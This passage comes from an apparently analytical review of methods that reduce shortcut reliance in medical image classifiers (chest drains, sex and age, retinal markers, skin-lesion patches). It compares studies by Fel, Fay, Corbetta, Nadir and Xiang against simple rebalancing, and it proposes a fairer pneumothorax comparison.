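or 10 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 37% to 73%. Fel and colleagues averaged three training runs, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few patients. The improvement from 33.3% to 56.0% corresponds to about six patients. It is plausible, especially since several methods produced similar gains, but small differences between the steered and balanced classifiers mean little.

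Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low in small samples, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If a classifier's true accuracy were 60% in all four groups, the lowest of the four measured accuracies would be around 50% on average. The classifiers may therefore be somewhat better than their scores. Even so, a classifier that misclassifies 44% of the patients in one group is far from ready for clinical use.

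The drain labels add further uncertainty because software produced them. Kina and Petersen, who also studied drains in CheXpert, trained a network to detect them and measured an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images. They then discarded every X-ray for which the network's prediction was uncertain. If some of Fel and colleagues' "no drain" patients actually had drains, the measured accuracies would be slightly wrong.

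The perfect match between drain and disease was artificial, but *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* cites earlier work that found classifiers also do better on patients with drains in CheXpert's ordinary data. Unlike the artificial data, ordinary data include untreated patients, and a developer can give them more weight. Fel and colleagues did not test the classifiers at another hospital, and they compared different patients instead of erasing the drain from the same X-ray.

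### Separating disease from sex and age

Other researchers have changed learned features in medical classifiers without penalising a concept direction. The MIMM-X method of Fay and colleagues splits the network's final features into separate parts, one for the disease and one for each confounder, such as sex or age. A classifier on each part learns to predict its own label. Another network estimates the mutual information between the disease part and the rest, which is zero if neither part carries any information about the other. Training minimises

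loss = weighted prediction losses + λ × mutual information

This approach goes further than reliance shaping because it tries to remove sex and age from the disease features altogether. It requires labels for every confounder. Hospitals usually record sex and age, but often not drains.

In the pleural effusion experiment, where sex and age were the shortcuts, Fay and colleagues compared MIMM-X with ordinary training and with rebalanced data:

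| Accuracy | Same pattern | Reversed | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.6% | 42.6% | 64.0% |
| Rebalanced data | 77.7% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| MIMM-X | 86.3% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

MIMM-X clearly reduced the network's reliance on sex and age, but so did rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare groups. When the pattern reversed, accuracy fell by 16 points with MIMM-X and by 7 points with rebalancing. Fay and colleagues consider a model to have avoided the shortcut if its accuracy doesn't drop in this way, and by that standard rebalancing did better.

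MIMM-X had a clearer advantage on brain MRI, where the task was to tell younger people from older ones and the shortcuts were sex and the source of the scan. Its accuracy was 84.2% when the shortcuts were linked to age as in training, and 82.8% when that link was reversed. Rebalancing scored 91.8% and 81.9%, and ordinary training 96.3% and 27.2%. However, MIMM-X depended on a step that adjusts the weights of the prediction losses during training. Without it, one version scored 94.2% and 33.2%, so the mutual information penalty alone did not prevent shortcut use.

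Fay and colleagues point out that rebalancing enlarged the brain training set by 224%, which slows training. That is a practical reason to prefer MIMM-X, but it isn't evidence that MIMM-X does more than rebalancing to change what the classifier relies on.

### Steering towards signs of disease

A developer who doesn't know the shortcut could instead encourage the network to use features that doctors recognise. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) did this for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*. They steered networks towards microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease.

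They needed outlines of microaneurysms, but only in a small additional dataset. To make examples of the concept, they cut out the outlined patches and pasted them onto healthy images. For comparison, they pasted patches of healthy tissue the same way, so that both sets contained signs of editing. They used 128 pairs to find the concept direction. One version of the penalty is

penalty = 1 − cosine similarity between z and its projection onto the concept direction

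where z is again the list of activations. The penalty is low when the activations point along the microaneurysm direction.

The researchers added artificial markers that matched the diagnosis in every training image, then switched the markers between the classes in the test images. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for healthy and diseased eyes:

| | Reversed markers, ordinary | Reversed markers, steered | No markers, ordinary | No markers, steered |
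|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 14.8% | 31.5% | 75.3% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.7% | 65.7% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 18.0% | 49.1% | 79.7% | 66.3% |

All four networks improved on reversed markers, but no single improvement was statistically significant. ResNet-152 hardly changed, and three of the four steered networks still did worse than guessing, so they must have continued to use the markers. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it rewards activations that resemble those for microaneurysms, and a network could learn to produce them in response to a marker.

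In a more realistic test than artificial markers, Corbetta and colleagues also tested a network on five other collections of retinal images. Feature steering raised average balanced accuracy on these only from 57.2% to 58.3%, and lowered it on the original collection from 96.8% to 94.7%.

Their results differ from Fel and colleagues' in two respects. Directions from trained probes worked best on the retinal images, whereas mean differences worked better for the birds. Computing the direction once also worked better than updating it, at least on simple artificial images. The different aims may explain this. A direction used to penalise an unwanted concept has to be updated when the representation shifts, but a changing direction can make training unstable when the aim is to pull activations towards a concept.

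As with map supervision, validation images that contained the shortcut were poorly suited to choosing the strength of the penalty. Tuning with these images made the networks hardly more robust, so the researchers used the settings from their experiments on artificial images instead.

### Comparing patients with and without devices

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on top of a frozen image encoder to give similar features to X-rays with the same diagnosis. The training gives the most weight to pairs from the same patient that differ only in whether a medical device is visible. This should remove information about the device from the features while keeping information about the disease.

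The method needs few labels for the shortcut. For CheXpert, the researchers labelled 10 X-rays for each combination of diagnosis and device, 40 in all. They averaged the encoder's features separately for X-rays with and without a device, then labelled every other training image by which average its features were closer to. These automatic labels had an AUROC of 0.973.

The task was to tell X-rays with a pneumothorax from X-rays with no finding. About 98% of the training images had either both a pneumothorax and a device or neither. In the test set, about half the patients in each class had a device. Worst-group accuracy was 35.6% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same encoder and 73.0% for SpurCon. But giving the rare groups more weight when training the linear classifier raised its worst-group accuracy to 71.0%.

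Most of the improvement therefore came from reweighting, which is much simpler than the new features. The smallest test group had only 416 X-rays, which gives a standard error of about 2 points at 73%, so the remaining difference is uncertain. SpurCon's advantage over reweighting was larger on photographs of skin lesions, where rulers were the shortcut (65.0% versus 58.6%).

The 73.0% can't be compared directly with Fel and colleagues' results. SpurCon's training data included hundreds of X-rays that contradicted the shortcut, the devices included more than chest drains, and the patients without a pneumothorax had no other findings.

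### Removing images with the shortcut

Xiang and colleagues changed the training data instead of the features. They used their model's descriptions to filter out skin photographs with coloured calibration patches, removing the 6,463 training images that matched the ten sets of phrases most closely associated with the affected group. They needed labels for that group to choose the phrases.

Even after the filtering, adding a patch made the classifier misclassify 59.9% of the photographs of malignant lesions that it had previously identified correctly. Since only the patch changed, these errors are more direct evidence that the classifier relies on patches than its accuracy on different groups of patients is.

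The patch may still have had such a large effect because the filter missed some affected images. It found 83.4% of the affected images, and 95.5% of the images it removed were affected. That left roughly 1,200 affected photographs in the training data, all of benign lesions, so a patch was still a good sign that a lesion was benign.

### Labels and baselines

The methods differ in how much a developer must know about the shortcut:

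| | Shortcut labels | Test of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | To balance 600 X-rays and choose settings | Drain and disease unrelated |
| Fay and colleagues | On all training images | Pattern removed and reversed |
| Corbetta and colleagues | None, but outlines of lesions | Markers removed and reversed |
| Nadir and colleagues | On 10 images per group | Device about equally common with and without disease |
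| Xiang and colleagues | To choose which phrases to filter | Patch added to the same image |

All five studies report some reduction in reliance on the shortcut. But in the three that also tested rebalancing or reweighting the data, this simpler approach did about as well on at least one chest X-ray task. Steering would be most valuable when the training data contain no counterexamples, which makes rebalancing impossible. Fel and colleagues' main training set had none, but their 600 additional X-rays included 300 patients with only a drain or only a pneumothorax. A developer who had those images could also train on them.

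### Steering against map supervision

None of these five studies compares steering with map supervision. Dreyer and colleagues came closest. Their internal penalty did better than a pixel-gradient penalty, but on everyday photographs rather than medical images. Viviano and colleagues compared activation matching with gradient penalties on X-rays, but their method used masks rather than a concept direction, so it wasn't feature steering in the same sense.

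A medical comparison would need X-rays with both outlines of the disease and labels for the shortcut. SIIM-ACR, a public pneumothorax dataset, has much of this. Kina and Petersen used its outlines to identify patients with a pneumothorax, and they used drain labels that other researchers had added to part of the dataset. Researchers could train the same network on the same X-rays with a penalty on its Grad-CAM maps, a penalty on the drain direction, or neither, and also test rebalancing and erasure as simpler alternatives. The encoder should be trainable, because neither penalty could change the features of a frozen one.

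The two penalties should also get a similar amount of annotation time, perhaps the same number of radiologist hours, because outlining a pneumothorax takes longer than noting whether a drain is present. Both methods would need several training runs and the same validation patients for tuning.

The smallest test group should have several hundred patients, because the standard error is at most 2.5 points with 400 patients but can reach 10 with 25. The researchers could erase the drain from some X-rays, add one to others, and count how often each classifier changes its diagnosis. A heatmap penalty can separate a text marker in the corner from the lungs much more easily than it can separate a drain, so repeating the test with a marker would show whether the result depends on the shortcut's position.
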